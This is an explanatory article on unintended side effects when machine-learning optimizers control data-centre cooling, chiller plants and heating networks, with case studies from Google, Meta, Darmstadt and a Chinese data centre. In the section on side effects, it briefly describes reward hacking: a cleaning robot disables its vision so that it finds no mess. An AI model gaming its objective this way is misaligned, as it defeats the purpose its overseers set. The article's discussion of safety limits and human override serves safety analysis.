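# Side effects when AI optimizes industrial processes, energy grids and agriculture

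## How an optimizer runs a plant, and what counts as a side effect

Machine learning now helps run many physical systems, including data-centre cooling, power-station boilers, chemical plants, sewage works, grid batteries and greenhouses. In each, a program called the optimizer repeatedly chooses settings, such as water temperature or air flow, to raise or lower a quantity called its objective, such as the energy used per hour. Because the parts of a plant affect one another, a setting that saves electricity may also change how fast a pump wears out or what leaves the chimney. Such a change is a side effect if nobody asked for it and the objective does not include it.

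Some optimizers run in advisory mode, where they suggest settings and a person decides whether to enter them. Others run in closed loop, sending settings to the equipment without a person approving each one. Both kinds sit on top of older control equipment, and the harm an optimizer can do depends a good deal on that equipment.

### The layers of control

To keep a tank of water at 70 °C, a plant can use a sensor that measures the temperature, a valve that changes the flow of heat, and a feedback controller. The controller compares the measurement with the target value, called the setpoint, and moves the valve to reduce the difference, called the error. This is usually a PID (proportional, integral and derivative) controller, whose output depends on the present error, the error that has built up over time, and how fast the error is changing.

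A PID controller holds a setpoint but does not choose it. The chemical engineer Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, describes a plant as a stack of layers that setpoints join together. At the bottom, the regulatory layer of PID controllers stops the process from drifting. Supervisory control sits above it and moves those controllers' setpoints, leaving the fast adjustments to them. At the top, an optimization layer looks for the cheapest way to operate, using a formula of this kind:

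cost = (feed price × feed) − (product price × product) + (energy price × energy)

The optimizer's formula does not include wear and emissions unless someone adds them. According to Skogestad, most plants have no separate optimization layer, so people do any economic optimization by hand or engineers build it into the lower control layers. *Supervisory control*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, also lists manual control as still common.

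The layers work at different speeds. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that each should respond four to ten times more slowly than the one below. A simple control loop completes about 98% of a requested change after four of its time constants (a measure of its response time), so it has nearly finished one change before the slower layer above sends the next. When the ratio falls to about three or less, the layers start to interfere with each other and the plant can oscillate.

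Protection against dangerous states is separate from all this. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE, distinguishes trips, which detect a dangerous condition and bring the equipment to a safe state, from interlocks, which block an action that could start a hazard. Engineers often use "interlock" for both. HSE says this protection should be independent of the control system, with separate power supplies and wiring routes, so that one failure cannot disable both. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) describes a simulated chemical plant in which the regulatory layer adjusts eleven valves and a stirrer every 36 seconds. The interlock halts the plant if the reactor passes 3,000 kilopascals or 175 °C, whatever the supervisory layer has requested.

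Operators watch over the stack and answer its alarms, but they are an imperfect safeguard. HSE's working figure is that an operator fails to take the right action about one time in ten, or one in a hundred where alarm design and training are exceptionally good. Problems can also escalate before operators notice them, so *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, advises caution with AI that directly influences control. It also recommends thresholds for going back to non-AI control. The fallback controller, a set of conventional rules, then takes over.

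A heating network in a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt has most of these parts. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller that decides every three minutes whether to run two combined heat and power units and a boiler, at which of two setpoints, and whether to charge or discharge a heat store. Local controllers still handle the pumps and valves. If the temperature in a buffer tank leaves the range from 45 to 85 °C while the factory is producing, the system goes back to the old rules until the temperature is back in range.

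### How the optimizer picks an action

Model predictive control (MPC) uses an explicit model of the plant. At each step, the program takes the latest measurements and searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost over a fixed period ahead, called the horizon. It applies only the first action, then measures again at the next step and repeats the search with the horizon moved forward. *Development and Experimental Evaluation of Grey-Box Models* (2019) describes such a scheme for a small energy plant, with forecasts of weather, demand and energy prices as inputs and a rule-based controller as backup. Skogestad dates MPC's industrial use to the mid-1970s, and it was common in refineries and petrochemical works by the end of the 1980s.

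Reinforcement learning does most of the computing during training, so choosing an action afterwards takes very little. The program learns a policy, a rule that turns the state of the plant into an action, from many examples of actions and the rewards that followed. Many methods do this by estimating a value for each action in each state, which is the total reward to expect from taking that action and following the policy afterwards. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward *t* steps ahead is weighted by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

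A constraint is a limit that the optimizer must respect, either on its own actions or on later sensor readings. MPC includes constraints directly in the problem it solves. In reinforcement learning, the common shortcut is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the optimizer violates a constraint. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* that good penalty sizes are hard to find and that penalties do not guarantee compliance. Even the standard constrained version of reinforcement learning keeps violations low only on average, while a reactor has to stay below its maximum temperature at every moment.

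One remedy is to check each action before it takes effect. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained a simple model to predict how an action would change a sensor reading one step later. When the prediction crossed a safety limit, their program replaced the action with the nearest one that stayed within it. The method never exceeded the limits in their simulations of objects moving inside a bounded space. It assumes that actions have fairly short-term consequences, as they do for the temperature of a cooling system.

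### Why plants learn from records

Textbook reinforcement learning works by trial and error. Dalal and colleagues note that a program that learns from penalties must break the limits often enough for the penalties to take effect. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), of Imperial College London and Shell, rule out running half-trained controllers on production plants because of safety and cost. The controller must therefore learn from a simulator or the plant's historical data. Durkin and colleagues prefer the data, since detailed simulators are expensive to build, slow to run and never quite match the plant.

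A program that learns from operating records can misjudge settings that operators never tried. Suppose they have always kept a cooling valve between 30% and 60% open. The data don't show what happens at 90%, so the program's estimate of how well that setting would work is a guess, and it may be far too high. Because the program looks for the action with the highest estimate, it tends to choose settings it has overestimated. The usual remedies keep the policy close to what operators did before, or lower the estimates for unfamiliar actions. Neither helps with a harm that no sensor recorded.

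Lademann and colleagues report on a controller that was trained in a simulator and then deployed on the Darmstadt network. In a two-day check, the simulator's figures were within 6% of the measured values for electricity and 5% for gas.

| Measure | Simulation, rules | Simulation, learned | Real plant, rules | Real plant, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
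| Shortfall below target temperature (kelvin) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Running time between stops (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Carbon dioxide (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

The real runs lasted only three days, compared with 90 in simulation, and started from different temperatures, so the small gaps in the real plant may mean little. The temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss, and it means the learned controller did its main job worse than the rules it replaced, though it kept the plant stable.

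### What counts as a side effect

The usual starting point is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because an objective that covers one task implicitly gives no weight to anything else in the room. Perfect learning and unlimited data would not fix this, because breaking the vase is the best action by the measure the designer wrote down.

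Amodei and colleagues distinguish side effects from two related problems. In reward hacking, the program scores well on its objective while defeating the objective's purpose, as when a cleaning robot switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess. In unsafe exploration, the program causes damage by trying things out while it learns. They also note that a system controlling an industrial process, unlike one that only makes recommendations, may cause harm that people cannot correct or oversee.

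Constraint violations and equipment faults are also distinct from side effects. In a constraint violation, the plant crosses a limit that its designers set for a problem they anticipated. An equipment fault is a breakdown, such as a stuck valve or a drifting sensor, and can happen under any controller. A side effect can occur even when every part works and the plant stays within every limit. However, a side effect such as extra wear may eventually cause a fault.

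In the Darmstadt example, the reward included a term for temperature deviations, so the 3.5-kelvin shortfall was poor performance on the objective rather than a side effect. A buffer tank above 85 °C would have been a constraint violation. The reward had no term for carbon dioxide, so any change in emissions was a side effect, in this case apparently a small and welcome one.

Identifying a change also requires a baseline. Amodei and colleagues suggest using a known safe policy. They also consider comparing the world with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, but they note that suddenly doing nothing can be harmful, for example when a robot is carrying a heavy box. Plants usually already have a safe policy in their fallback controller. The clearest evidence of a side effect therefore comes from comparing the plant under the optimizer with the same plant under its old rules,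 in similar conditions.

### Four routes to a side effect

The simplest way for a side effect to arise is for the optimizer's model to leave something out. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, argue that every model of a complex setting is incomplete, whether a person wrote it or a machine learned it. Sometimes nobody thought of the missing quantity. Often nobody measures it, as can happen with nitrous oxide from sewage treatment. Sometimes engineers know about it but cannot put a price on it, which Lademann and colleagues report for wear and security of supply.

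Damage may also occur after the period the optimizer considers. In MPC, damage beyond the horizon has no weight unless the designer adds a term for it. In reinforcement learning, the discount factor has a similar effect. With decisions every three minutes, a day contains 480 steps, so at a discount factor of 0.99, damage one day away has a weight of 0.99^480, or about 0.8%. Metal fatigue that takes years to show would have almost no weight. Lademann and colleagues saw a mild form of this. Their controller made no use of daily swings in energy prices, which they attributed partly to the discount factor and partly to the lack of forecasts.

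Several optimizers can together cause a side effect that none of them causes alone. *Computers and the Conservation of Energy* (2010) describes this for boilers, turbines and furnaces on one industrial site, where the best setting for each unit does not guarantee the best result for the plant and may even worsen it. The same thing can happen on a power grid, where no single household's objective includes the total load. Thousands of thermostats or car chargers can follow one signal and switch at the same moment, which is known as synchronization.

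Finally, people and markets respond to the optimizer. Cheaper cooling may lead a company to cool more, which reduces the saving (a rebound effect), and a market price can move once enough bidders use the same strategy. CISA guidance warns that staff who rely on AI may miss safety information that the AI has missed, and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. The guidance includes no measurements of either effect.

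### Why operators set limits

A small calculation shows how an uncounted harm changes the result and why a rough limit can correct most of the error. Suppose a controller chooses a setting *u* between 0 and 1. The energy cost is 10 − 4*u*, so a higher setting saves energy. The setting also causes a harm worth 6*u*², which the objective leaves out.

| Setting *u* | Energy cost | Uncounted harm | True cost |
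|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no optimization) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1/3 (true optimum) | 8.67 | 0.67 | 9.33 |
| 0.5 (with a cap) | 8 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| 2/3 | 7.33 | 2.67 | 10 |
| 1 (the controller's choice) | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The controller minimizes only the energy column, so it sets *u* = 1. This cuts the cost it measures by 40% but raises the true cost to 12, compared with 10 without the controller. The true cost is 10 − 4*u* + 6*u*². Its slope, −4 + 12*u*, is zero at *u* = 1/3, where the cost reaches its minimum of 9.33. If an operator forbids settings above 0.5, the controller sets *u* = 0.5 and the true cost is 9.5, which is three quarters of the possible reduction.

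The textbook answer is to include the harm in the objective, which works if the harm is given the right weight. Suppose the operator guesses half the true figure, 3*u*² instead of 6*u*². The controller then picks *u* = 2/3, and the harm cancels the whole gain. If the operator guesses a third of the true figure, the controller goes back to *u* = 1, as if the harm had been left out. Capping *u* at 0.5 requires much less knowledge. It beats no optimization as long as the harm is below 8*u*², and the operator can choose the cap from experience, for instance by staying within the range where the plant has run for years without trouble.

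If there had been no harm, the cap would have wasted 2 units of saving. A looser cap of 2/3 lowers the true cost only from 12 to 10, which is no better than leaving the optimizer off. Where a sensor can measure the harm, a limit on the reading is usually better than a limit on the setting, because the controller can then push the setting further on days when the harm is small. Skogestad advises keeping a margin, or "backoff", inside any hard limit of this sort, because readings overshoot while the plant is adjusting.

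The Darmstadt engineers used both a penalty and a fixed limit to discourage wear. The reward included a penalty each time a unit switched on, and they used the old rule-based strategy as a reference for its weight. They also prevented the optimizer from switching off a heat and power unit until it had run for three hours, the minimum average running time that the manufacturer specifies.

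## Data-centre cooling at Google and Meta

Almost all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so a data centre must remove heat about as fast as its servers draw power. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes the three loops that do this at a conventional site. In the first, air or liquid carries heat from the servers to a second loop of chilled water. A chiller, a large refrigeration machine, moves the heat from the chilled water into a third loop, and a cooling tower releases it outdoors. Fans, pumps and compressors drive the loops, and the cheapest combination of their settings changes with the weather and the servers' workload.

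### From recommendations to direct control

In about 2014, Google began using machine learning to model its data centres' efficiency. Data Center Knowledge's *Google Using Machine Learning to Boost Data Center Efficiency* reported that Joe Kava, who ran the data centres, wanted engineers at that stage to review whatever the model recommended.

By 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had a system that recommended settings to operators. Evans and Gao (2016) explain in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that they trained a group of neural networks on records from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. Two further groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break an operating limit.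 In a live test, PUE dropped when operators switched the recommendations on and rose again when they switched them off.

The energy used for cooling fell by 40%. Evans and Gao equate this to a 15% cut in the PUE overhead, which is the electricity a site uses for everything except computing. At a site with a PUE of 1.20, the overhead is 0.20 units of electricity for each unit used for computing. A 15% cut reduces this to 0.17, so total electricity use falls by 2.5%. Some later accounts confuse the overhead with PUE itself. Data Centre Magazine (2026), for example, reports a 15% improvement in overall PUE, which would take the same site from 1.20 to an implausible 1.02.

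Operators liked the savings but not the work. In Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, a podcast interview, Gao recalls that they grew tired of checking their email every 15 minutes for instructions to enter by hand. Google therefore moved to closed-loop control, which Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe as a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

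1. A program in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors in the cooling plant.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature.
3. The program selects the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfies the safety constraints.
4. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen actions against its own limits and then carries them out.

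The new system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling at launch than the plant had used before, and about 30% less nine months later. Google credited the improvement to extra training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million over roughly the same period. The baseline was the plant's past performance, so changes in weather, workload or equipment may account for part of the gain. Google gave no figures for individual sites, and Electronics Cooling (2018) reported that much of the company's data remained unpublished.

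### The eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms, most in one line each. They do not say which failure each mechanism addresses, so the failures in the right-hand column below are inferred from what the mechanisms do.

| Mechanism | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation: the program discards actions in which it has low confidence | The model overrates settings that the plant has rarely or never used |
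| Two-layer verification: the cloud program checks each action, and the local controls check it again | The cloud program makes a mistake, or lacks a limit that applies at that site |
| Constant communication between the cloud and the plant | The connection drops and the plant keeps following old instructions |
| Continuous monitoring for constraint violations | An action passes both checks but still pushes the plant over a limit |
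| Automatic failover to a neutral state | A violation continues until a person notices it |
| Smooth transfer during failover | A sudden change of settings upsets the plant |
| Conventional rules as a backup | Nothing is left to run the plant once the program is off |
| Human override at any time | People notice a problem that the program has missed |

Uncertainty estimation matters because the plant's records cover so few of the ways it could be run. Gao gives the example of ten machines with ten settings each, which allow 10 billion combinations. He reckons that operators of a modern data centre have tried perhaps 0.00001% of the possible combinations.

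Seven of the eight mechanisms do nothing about a side effect that nobody anticipated. If no limit covers water, for example, a setting that doubles evaporation will pass both checks, and the monitoring will raise no alarm. The eighth, human override, could help only if somebody reads the water meter and connects the change to the controller.

As a broader precaution, Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range than it might have allowed, and acknowledged that this gave up some energy savings in return for safety and reliability. A narrow range gives some protection even against unidentified harms. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured. It did not say how much saving it had given up, and the amount cannot be calculated from the gap between 40% in 2016 and 30% in 2018, because the two figures use different measures and baselines.

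### Surprising actions

Gao was at a Google data centre in Iowa when the first recommendations arrived. He had helped design the cooling system, yet he and the operators thought the program had learned the wrong thing. They tried its settings anyway, and energy use fell. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018) reports that the program later changed a Midwestern plant's settings during a tornado watch. Operators found the change counterintuitive, but closer examination showed that it was the right way to save energy in those conditions.

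Operators learned from the system to spread the cooling load across more machines rather than fewer, a surprising result with a simple physical explanation. The power that a pump or fan needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a pump at half speed uses about an eighth of the power. Two pumps at half speed can therefore move as much water as one at full speed for about a quarter of the electricity, although real pumps save less than this.

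The other surprise came in winter, when the program made colder water than usual. Dan Fuenffinger, a Google operator, said this reduced the energy needed for cooling inside the data centre. Cold outdoor air can chill water with little energy, and each litre of colder water can absorb more heat, so equipment further along the cooling system can presumably run more slowly.

Gao calls the 2016 savings "pure gain" because the program kept to operators' existing limits on temperature, pump speed and how quickly chillers could switch on and off. But the energy meter and those limits cover only part of what might change. Spreading the load means more machines are running, though each works less hard. Very cold water can cause condensation on pipes or ice in a cooling tower. Google has not reported either problem, nor has it published figures on wear or water use at these sites.

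To check whether a surprising action is harmless, an operator can look for a physical explanation, as with the pumps, and switch the program on and off to confirm that it causes the saving. The operator also has to compare water use, equipment starts and running hours in both states to detect side effects. People had time to question an odd recommendation in 2016, but a closed-loop system that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so most checking has to be done through measurements and limits.

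PUE can mislead because the small fans inside servers count as computing equipment. Suppose a site uses 1,000 kWh for computing and 200 kWh for everything else. Warmer supply air cuts the non-computing use to 170 kWh, but the servers' fans speed up and add 40 kWh to the computing use. PUE improves from 1.20 to 1.16, while total electricity use rises from 1,200 to 1,210 kWh. Temperature limits restrict how far an optimizer can exploit this, and Google's accounts contain no sign that it happened in its data centres.

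### When saving electricity costs water

Many data centres get rid of heat by evaporating water, either in a cooling tower or by misting the air that cools the servers. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 megajoules of heat. Removing one kilowatt-hour of heat (3.6 megajoules) entirely by evaporation therefore takes 3.6 ÷ 2.4 = 1.5 kilograms, or 1.5 litres, of water. At that rate, a site that gives off 10 megawatts of heat would evaporate 15,000 litres an hour. The actual figure is lower because some of the heat warms the air instead, but operators also have to drain and replace some of a tower's water as minerals build up in it.

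The usual measure of data-centre water efficiency is water usage effectiveness (WUE), in litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing electricity. According to TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year*, the 2025 figure was 1.15 for Google and 0.12 for Amazon, which uses air-based cooling 90% of the time.

PUE doesn't measure water use, so an optimizer that minimizes it may raise or lower water use, depending on how it saves electricity. Making a chiller work less usually saves both electricity and water, because the tower has to remove heat from the chiller's motor as well as from the servers. If the servers give off 1,000 kWh of heat and the chiller uses 150 kWh, the tower must reject 1,150 kWh, which takes up to 1,725 litres of water. If better settings cut the chiller's use by 40%, to 90 kWh, the maximum falls by about 5%, to 1,635 litres.

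Lower electricity use also saves water at power stations, many of which evaporate water for cooling. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) says US data centres directly consume 17 to 19 billion gallons of water a year, and cites an estimate that generating the electricity they used in 2023 consumed 211 billion gallons.

The conflict arises when a site can save electricity by evaporating water. A dry cooler blows outdoor air over sealed pipes and evaporates no water, but it generally needs more power. Bikash Koley, Google's vice president of global infrastructure, said in Axios' *Google pushes water standards amid data center backlash* (2026) that choosing air cooling over evaporative cooling raises energy use by an average of 10%, and that the gap about doubles in hot weather.

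A site that uses 1,000 kWh in total with evaporative cooling would need about 1,100 kWh with air cooling. Evaporation saves 100 kWh but uses up to 1,500 litres of water, or up to 15 litres per kilowatt-hour saved. Masanet's figures for water consumption at power stations, excluding hydroelectric dams, range from zero to just under 5 litres per kilowatt-hour. The site would therefore save less than 500 litres at power stations, which is less than a third of the 1,500 litres evaporated. Even if evaporation saved twice as much electricity on a hot day, the site would still use more water overall.

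Hydroelectric power can reverse that result because reservoirs lose water to evaporation. Analysts disagree about how much of that loss to attribute to electricity generation. Masanet cites US figures of 4.32 or 84 litres per kilowatt-hour, depending on the accounting method. At the higher figure, saving 100 kilowatt-hours would avoid 8,400 litres of evaporation.

Where a data centre uses water matters as well as how much, because it usually draws on the local supply, while the power station may be in another river basin. The Water Foundation says that two-thirds of new US data-centre construction since 2022 has been in areas already under high water stress. About two-thirds of Google's data centres use evaporative cooling. The company argues that this method relieves the electricity grid where water is plentiful, and says it avoids water-intensive methods in more stressed regions.

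An optimizer that controlled both wet and dry cooling and minimized only PUE would choose evaporation whenever it saved electricity, even in a drought. Adding the price of water to its objective might not change this. At illustrative prices of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and 0.2 cents per litre, evaporating 15 litres to save one kilowatt-hour would cost 3 cents and save 8 cents. A cap on water use would give firmer protection. The conflict between saving water and saving electricity may weaken as designs change, since Masanet notes that new AI equipment may accept coolant at 45 °C, which a dry cooler can supply in outdoor air of up to about 40 °C.

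### Meta's airflow controller

Meta's cooling shows how a controller can save both electricity and water. Most of its existing data centres cool their servers with outdoor air, which passes through filters and a misting chamber before large fans push it into the server area. The mist cools the air in hot weather and moistens it when it is too dry. The supply air must stay between 18 and 30 °C and between 13% and 80% relative humidity.

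In 2024 Meta described a reinforcement-learning controller that had been setting the supply airflow at one of its data-centre regions since 2021. The temperature and humidity limits stayed fixed. Meta's engineers trained the controller in a physics-based simulator of the building. They started from recorded conditions, tried many airflow settings, and used the ones with the best results to update the controller's policy. They could also simulate conditions that the site had never experienced.

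On average, the pilot used 20% less energy for the supply fans and 4% less water, and temperatures stayed within the permitted range. Water use fell because less air passed through the misting chamber when the weather was hot or dry. The two figures are roughly consistent, because under the cube rule a 20% cut in fan energy needs only about 7% less air, so the water saving should be much smaller than the energy saving.

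Meta wanted to reduce water as well as energy use, so the 4% water saving was at least partly intended. The company did not publish the volume of water saved or explain how it estimated what the old controls would have used. It also gave no figures for the servers' own fans, which may have worked harder with less air. Still, the controller kept its saving over a couple of years of real operation, unlike the simulator-trained controller at Darmstadt, which lost its advantage on the real plant.

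### A production trial in China

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller using only operating records. They worked in two server rooms of a large commercial data centre in China that hosts a video-sharing website. Each room has 10 or 11 air-cooling units, which blow air over pipes of chilled water. The controller sets each unit's fan speed and water-valve opening. It learned from 20 months of records for one room and 15 months for the other.

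The reward has this general form:

reward = constant − *a* × (fan speeds cubed) − *b* × (cold-aisle heat penalty) − *c* × (valve openings) − *d* × (outlet-air heat penalty)

The servers draw their air from the cold aisle, which has a temperature limit of 25 °C. The heat penalties are close to zero well below their limits and grow steadily above them. The valve term is included because a wider opening draws more chilled water and can raise energy use upstream.

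The data centre's operator let the controller manage 4 air-cooling units in each room, then 6, then all of them. The trial totalled more than 2,000 hours during 2024, and Zhan and colleagues report no violations of the safety or operating limits. They measured efficiency as the electricity used by the air-cooling units as a percentage of the electricity used by the servers.

| Control method | Room A (%) | Room B (%) |
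|---|---|---|
| Existing PID controllers, May | 4.32–4.42 | 6.03–6.04 |
| Learned controller on 4 units, May | 3.62–3.68 | 5.16–5.19 |
| Learned controller on 6 units, September | 3.63 | 5.06 |
| Learned controller on all units, autumn | 3.40 | 4.85 |

These reductions of 14% to 21% apply only to the air-cooling units, not to the chillers, pumps and cooling towers that supply the cold water. When the program controlled all the units, it saved electricity equal to about 1% of what the servers used. The largest savings come from comparing autumn runs with a baseline from May, although the learned controller also did better in a pair of consecutive 14-day runs in June and July.

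The program tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider. This could have moved some of the energy use to the chilled-water plant, which was not included in the measurement, so Zhan and colleagues checked for it. In a before-and-after test in each room, neither the speed of the chilled-water pumps nor the temperature of the incoming water changed noticeably. Few other published trials include such a check. But each test covered only two days, and two rooms may use too little of a large site's chilled water for a change to show. They also did not report how much electricity the chillers used or how much water the cooling towers used. Since the servers produced the same heat under either controller, a large change in evaporation seems unlikely.

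Faster wear on the fans and valves is harder to rule out, because the trial did not measure it. The old controllers left several fans at almost constant speed for long periods, while the learned controller adjusted them continually. Each command was an average of the learned controller's last five outputs, to smooth these changes.

Zhan and colleagues could test rival methods only on a small 22-server rig, where overheating would do less damage. Two of the other learning methods used less energy there but let the cold aisle exceed its temperature limit, which shows that a program can save energy by cooling too little.

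### Where these systems stand in 2026

Companies now sell AI control of cooling. Uptime Institute (2026), an industry body, surveyed data-centre suppliers in June 2026. It found that 37% offered AI features, and cooling optimization was among the most common uses. Three-quarters said that at least some customers were hesitant because of concerns about data quality. Gao left Google to co-found Phaidra, which runs cooling systems for other companies. Google later tested its own approach in two commercial buildings with the equipment maker Trane.

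*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with the algorithms. According to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), the 40% saving Google reported in 2016 is still the best-known benchmark, and reported savings are not always comparable and do not always predict what another site would achieve. The highlights of Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) do not mention the cooling controller. Meta said in 2024 that it was extending its system to its existing data centres, but it does not appear to have published later results.

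Meta's 4% reduction appears to be the only measured effect of a learned controller on water use that an operator has published. It is plausible from the physics that an energy-saving controller will waste water, but there appears to be no documented case.

Company totals do not show how a cooling controller affects water use. Google's water consumption rose by 34% in 2025, to 10.9 billion gallons, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Its electricity demand rose by 37% in the same year as it built more data centres, and the figures do not separate the effect of a controller from that growth. Masanet adds that many large operators do not disclose water use for individual sites, so people outside the company could miss even a substantial increase at one data centre.

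## Chillers in two commercial buildings

Google and DeepMind have described BCOOLER, a controller closely related to the one for their data centres, in far more detail than the original. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports live tests at two sites, run with the building-controls company Trane Technologies. One site was a university plant that cools several campus buildings, and the other was a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The paper covers mistakes and repairs as well as savings, and much of it concerns the limits BCOOLER had to stay within.

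### The plant and its twelve settings

As in a data centre, chillers cool the water that has absorbed the building's heat, and cooling towers release that heat outdoors. The water that flows between the chillers and the towers is called condenser water. In cold enough weather, some plants can switch off the chillers' compressors and let the outdoor air cool the water, a method called free cooling.

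Conventional rules normally decide which machines run and at what setpoints. BCOOLER took over most of those decisions, and the rules stayed available as the fallback controller. Its objective was to minimize the energy that the chiller plant used in each five-minute step. At one site it had 12 settings to choose:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Water temperature at each of three chillers (three settings) | 40–52°F |
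| Chillers running | 0–3 |
| Cooling towers running | 1–3 |
| Cooling-tower water temperature | 40–100°F |
| Condenser-water flow | 700–5,400 gallons a minute |
| Condenser-water pumps running | 1–3 |
| Pressure difference in the chilled-water loop | 12.5–20 psi |
| Chilled-water pumps running | 1–3 |
| Chillers in free-cooling mode | 0–3 |
| Water temperature in free-cooling mode | 42–52°F |

The objective covered only the chiller plant, so it left out the fans that move air through the buildings. Only the limits accounted for comfort, humidity and wear. Without them, the objective would favour warmer chilled water, because a chiller needs less energy to produce it. *Chiller System Design and Control*, a Trane design manual, warns that air may then leave the cooling coils too warm to keep humidity under control. In systems with variable-speed pumps, the pumps also use more energy, which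 often cancels the saving.

### How BCOOLER chose an action

Even with only four values for each continuous setting, the plant has about 10 million possible combinations. BCOOLER narrowed these down in four steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations that obeyed every limit on the settings themselves, most of them close to the current settings.
2. Ten neural networks predicted what each combination would do over the next 15 minutes, including the plant's average power use and the highest or lowest value of each sensor reading that had a limit.
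3. It discarded any combination whose predicted reading, plus a margin for uncertainty, would cross a limit.
4. From the rest, it picked the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty.

The prediction was the average of the ten networks' outputs, and the margin was their standard deviation, a measure of how much the outputs differed. Suppose the supply water must not exceed 45°F, and the networks predict 44.2°F on average. If the margin is 0.5°F, the adjusted prediction is 44.7°F and the action passes. If the margin is 1.0°F, the adjusted prediction is 45.2°F and the action fails.

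The ten networks had the same design but started from different random weights and trained on the data in a different order. Their predictions therefore tended to be close together for settings that were common in the data and further apart for unfamiliar ones. But all ten trained on the same records, so an error in the records could skew all their predictions without widening the margin.

One standard deviation is also a small margin. If prediction errors followed a bell curve with that standard deviation, an action whose adjusted prediction was exactly at the limit would violate the limit about one time in six. An optimizer that saves energy by warming the water will often choose actions near the limit.

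BCOOLER treated uncertainty about energy similarly, except when it was exploring. Suppose setting A has a predicted power use of 500 kW with an uncertainty of 5 kW, and setting B has 490 kW with an uncertainty of 20 kW. Normally BCOOLER added the uncertainty to the prediction, so it compared 505 with 510 and chose A. In 5% of its decisions it subtracted the uncertainty instead and compared 495 with 470, which made it more likely to choose B. These experiments gave it data on unfamiliar settings, but it could only choose settings that had passed the checks in step 3.

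It needed the data because it could learn little from the plants' records. The conventional rules always responded to the same conditions in the same way, so many settings had hardly ever changed. Networks trained on those records predicted energy use well from the weather and the building's demand, without using the settings at all. Such a network is useless for control because it cannot predict which actions would save energy or break a limit.

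Luo and colleagues found the problem, which ordinary accuracy scores did not show, by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. Engineers expected, for instance, that two chillers would use more energy than one when demand is low but less when demand is high. The team then cut the networks' sensor readings from 176 to 50. They also trained only on data from days when BCOOLER was in control, although they had about ten times as much data from days when the rules were in control. BCOOLER retrained every day.

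### The savings

In each three-month test, BCOOLER and the conventional rules controlled the chillers on alternate days. Luo and colleagues discarded data from the first two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. They compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the 9% to the campus and the 13% to the mixed-use complex.

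This design gives better evidence than Google's comparison of its data centres with their own past, because both controllers ran in the same season on the same equipment. Engineers had also tuned the conventional rules before the tests, which made those rules harder to outperform.

Part of the saving came from colder condenser water. Producing it took more power in the cooling towers, but the chillers saved more than that. The rules had kept the water's temperature setpoint fixed, while BCOOLER adjusted it to the conditions. BCOOLER saved the most in cool weather and at low demand. On hot days the machines ran close to full capacity, which left little to optimize. One of the tests ran from 19 July to 1 November 2021, so the full-year average could differ. The economics survey describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

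Luo and colleagues say that occupants were as comfortable as before, because BCOOLER kept to the limits about as well as the rules did. They found no side effects, but they do not report data on complaints, indoor humidity, the towers' water use or wear on the machines, which could have revealed some.

### Writing down the limits

BCOOLER had to stay within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. It could guarantee that it met the action limits by checking each setting before sending it. Meeting the sensor limits depended on predictions, and the building managers accepted occasional small violations.

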